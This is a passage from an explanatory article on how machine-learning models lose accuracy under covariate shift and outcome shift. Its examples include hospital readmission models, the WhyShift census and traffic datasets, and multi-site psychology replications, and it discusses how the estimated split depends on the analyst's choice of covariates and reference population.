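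They applied this to a readmission model developed at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The tests identified the number of emergency department visits as a likely cause of both covariate and outcome shift, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After correcting this difference, the researchers no longer found a group with a significant loss of accuracy from covariate shift.

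The method needs a lot of data. In a simulation where outcome shift affected only one group, it detected the shift in 56% of runs with 8,000 cases from each population, though the two kernel tests used for comparison did worse. With less data, the search for explanations tends to list more variables, because it includes every variable it cannot rule out from the data.

### How the split depends on the analyst's choices

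The outcome part is an average of h_Q(X) − h_P(X), so it depends on the population used for the average. In the hospital example, only the chronically ill have a different admission rate in the target, so the outcome part grows with their share of that population.

| Population for comparing outcome mechanisms | Share chronically ill | Outcome part | Percentage of the total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
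| Source | 20% | 0.008 | 10% |
| Shared population of Cai and colleagues | 36% | 0.014 | 17% |
| Target | 60% | 0.024 | 29% |

Cai and colleagues also tried other definitions of the shared population and found that their conclusions changed little. But one definition includes only covariate patterns whose frequencies in the two populations are similar enough, and its cut-off is arbitrary. If the analyst excludes patterns more than 2.5 times as common in one hospital as in the other, the chronically ill drop out and the outcome part is zero.

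The choice of covariates can matter even more. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the target's admission rate is higher because more of its chronically ill patients are severely ill. The simple split, averaged over the target, then gives three different results for the same two hospitals and model, depending on the covariates used.

| Covariates used in the split | Covariate part | Outcome part |
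|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.084 |
| Chronic illness | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Chronic illness and its severity | 0.084 | 0 |

The estimated outcome shift thus depends partly on which covariates the dataset records. When it accounts for most of a drop, the outcome mechanisms may really differ between the populations, or the dataset may lack the covariates that distinguish them. A poor classifier can also inflate the estimate. If it overlooks chronic illness, it gives every patient the same weight, and the whole 0.084 appears to be outcome shift.

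With images, the covariates in the split can be features that a neural network has learned. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use in satellite photographs, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They attributed none of the ordinary network's 7.4-point drop in accuracy to outcome shift. The other network, which had been trained to find features that look alike in old and new images, dropped 7.0 points, and they attributed 5.3 of these to outcome shift. Making the features look alike had reduced the part of the drop due to covariate shift but changed how the features related to land use.

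### Tables of census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method of Cai and colleagues to WhyShift, its collection of five datasets on income, health insurance, moving house, taxi journeys and road accidents. The paper examines one source and one target closely in each of seven settings. The last column below is the drop in accuracy multiplied by the percentage of that drop due to outcome shift.

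| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to outcome shift | Outcome part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
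| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0 |

In the five comparisons between places, outcome shift caused most of the drop. If the part of the drop due to outcome shift is similar when averaged over the whole target, a covariate-shift estimate for Puerto Rico would have predicted a drop of about one point instead of ten. Such an estimate would have been much more accurate for the same insurance prediction seven years later. The researchers created the comparison between age groups artificially because they had found so few natural examples in which covariate shift dominated.

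The seven targets were chosen to cover a wide range of outcome shifts, so the table does not show how common each kind is. The paper also analyses 169 source-target pairs. It reports in one passage that outcome shift was the main cause of the performance drop in 80% of the pairs, and in another that it caused more than half of the drop in 87%. It describes the 169 both as the possible pairs in the seven settings and as pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

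A study that included only large performance drops would miss many outcome shifts that improve performance or partly offset the effect of the covariates. It would probably leave out the earlier case where chronically ill patients have an admission rate of 0.05, because the Brier score is only 0.018 worse than in the source. The covariate-shift estimate in that case is still off by more than twice that amount.

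The pairs are also not fully independent, because every target in a setting is compared with the same source. An unusual feature of the Nebraska data, for example, could affect every comparison with another state.

Outcome shift also made it harder to choose a model using source data. Liu and colleagues compared thousands of model configurations in each of the seven settings. Source accuracy explained 75% of the variation in target accuracy for the change from 2010 to 2017 and 84% for the two age groups. In the comparisons between places, it explained between 4% and 51%.

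Older benchmarks had suggested smaller differences in outcome mechanisms. They typically compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, within one dataset. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group, measured its error in the smallest, and compared this with the lowest error that the same type of model could achieve there. The two errors were close, which suggests that similar rules work well in both groups. But this comparison can miss outcome shifts that make the covariate-shift estimate wrong. If 45% of chronically ill target patients need admission instead of 40%, the best classifier still predicts that none of them will, so the two errors are equal. The covariate-shift estimate of the error rate is still 3 percentage points too low.

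The same group later expanded the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), which covers eight tabular datasets and 172 pairs. Outcome shift was still the most common kind, and training methods designed to withstand a change of population did no better than ordinary ones. Because the paper extends the original study, it is not independent confirmation.

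Three studies have examined the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, each with its own model and sample. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because of outcome shift, and that income contributed most to that shift. Singh and colleagues found an average drop of 13.7%. In their study, outcome shift and covariate shift each harmed some group, and demographic variables could explain both. Both studies found that outcome shift matters here, but they identified different variables. One reason may be that Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables and ranked only the others, so these three could not have come first.

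Liu and colleagues conjecture that outcome shift is less common with images and text, because a photograph or a sentence usually contains most of the information that determines its label. They did not measure this. The conjecture is more plausible for naming an object in a photograph than for predicting something the input only partly determines, such as predicting from an X-ray whether a patient will later need surgery.

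### Replications at many sites

The psychology experiments that Jin and colleagues analysed used a shared protocol across sites, which removes many of the usual reasons for outcomes to differ between them. Even so, a 2023 analysis by Lu and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

This is consistent with their finding that outcome shifts were typically no larger than covariate shifts, because they measure the two shifts on different scales. They divide the covariate part by the standard deviation of the variation that the covariates explain, and the outcome part by the standard deviation of the remaining variation.

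Suppose that covariates explain only 1% of the variance in a result. In units of the result's standard deviation, the explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining part has one of about 0.995. If each part shifts by 0.2 of its own standard deviation in the same direction, the covariates move the average by 0.02 and everything else moves it by 0.199. Adjusting for the covariates removes only 9% of the difference, even though the standardised shifts are equal. Age and political ideology may predict the result of a psychology experiment about this weakly.

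Jin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. If many small, unrelated influences make one site's population differ from another's, they should shift the recorded and unrecorded characteristics by similar amounts. The observed covariates then act as a sample of all the characteristics that could have shifted. This reasoning fails when one specific cause, such as a hospital's decision to start home visits, affects the outcome but not the covariates.

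Even where the pattern holds, the limit can be too wide to be useful. In the hospital example, the covariate shift raises the expected loss by 0.060, which equals the standard deviation of h_P(X) in the source, so the standardised covariate shift is 1. The losses have a standard deviation of about 0.22 within groups, so an outcome shift of the same standardised size could move the target risk that far above or below the estimate of 0.180. The limit therefore allows any risk from 0.100, the lowest possible value, to about 0.40.

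The limit is more informative when the covariates differ less. If 25% of target patients are chronically ill instead of 60%, the standardised covariate shift is 0.125 and the estimate is 0.128, so the target risk should be between about 0.100 and 0.155. But Jin and colleagues studied experimental results, usually treatment effects, and the losses of a hospital model may not follow the same pattern.

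### Applying these results to a new target

The evidence makes it reasonable to expect outcome shift when a model based on census-type data is moved from one place to another, but there is less evidence about other moves. WhyShift's closely examined settings include only one natural comparison over time, and the two readmission models gave different results. Covariate shift caused most of the drop in performance when the new patients came from the same hospital, while both kinds of shift reduced performance for some patients when the model was moved to a different hospital.

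How often outcome shift occurs does not determine the error of a new estimate. The percentages in WhyShift are shares of a drop in accuracy, so 80% of a 2-point drop is smaller than 30% of a 20-point drop. They also depend on the shared population and on the covariates that the census recorded. An analyst with richer data might find less outcome shift between the same two states.

These datasets also don't show whether a new estimate will be too high or too low. The lung cancer estimates, for example, may well be too high because of the trial's CT scans. Studies that collect cases where a model did unexpectedly badly contain little information about such errors.

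Records of earlier estimates for the same kind of model and outcome would be more useful, provided they include cases where performance improved. For each earlier target, the records would need to include E_Q[h_Q(X) − h_P(X)] in units of the loss, calculated with covariates that a new analyst would also have. A hospital could use these records to widen its confidence interval, as described earlier. For example, a hospital might need a Brier score below 0.25 and have a covariate-shift estimate of 0.180. If such estimates at 20 similar hospitals had all come within 0.03 of the true value, that record would be more relevant than the percentage of census comparisons in which outcome shift dominated.
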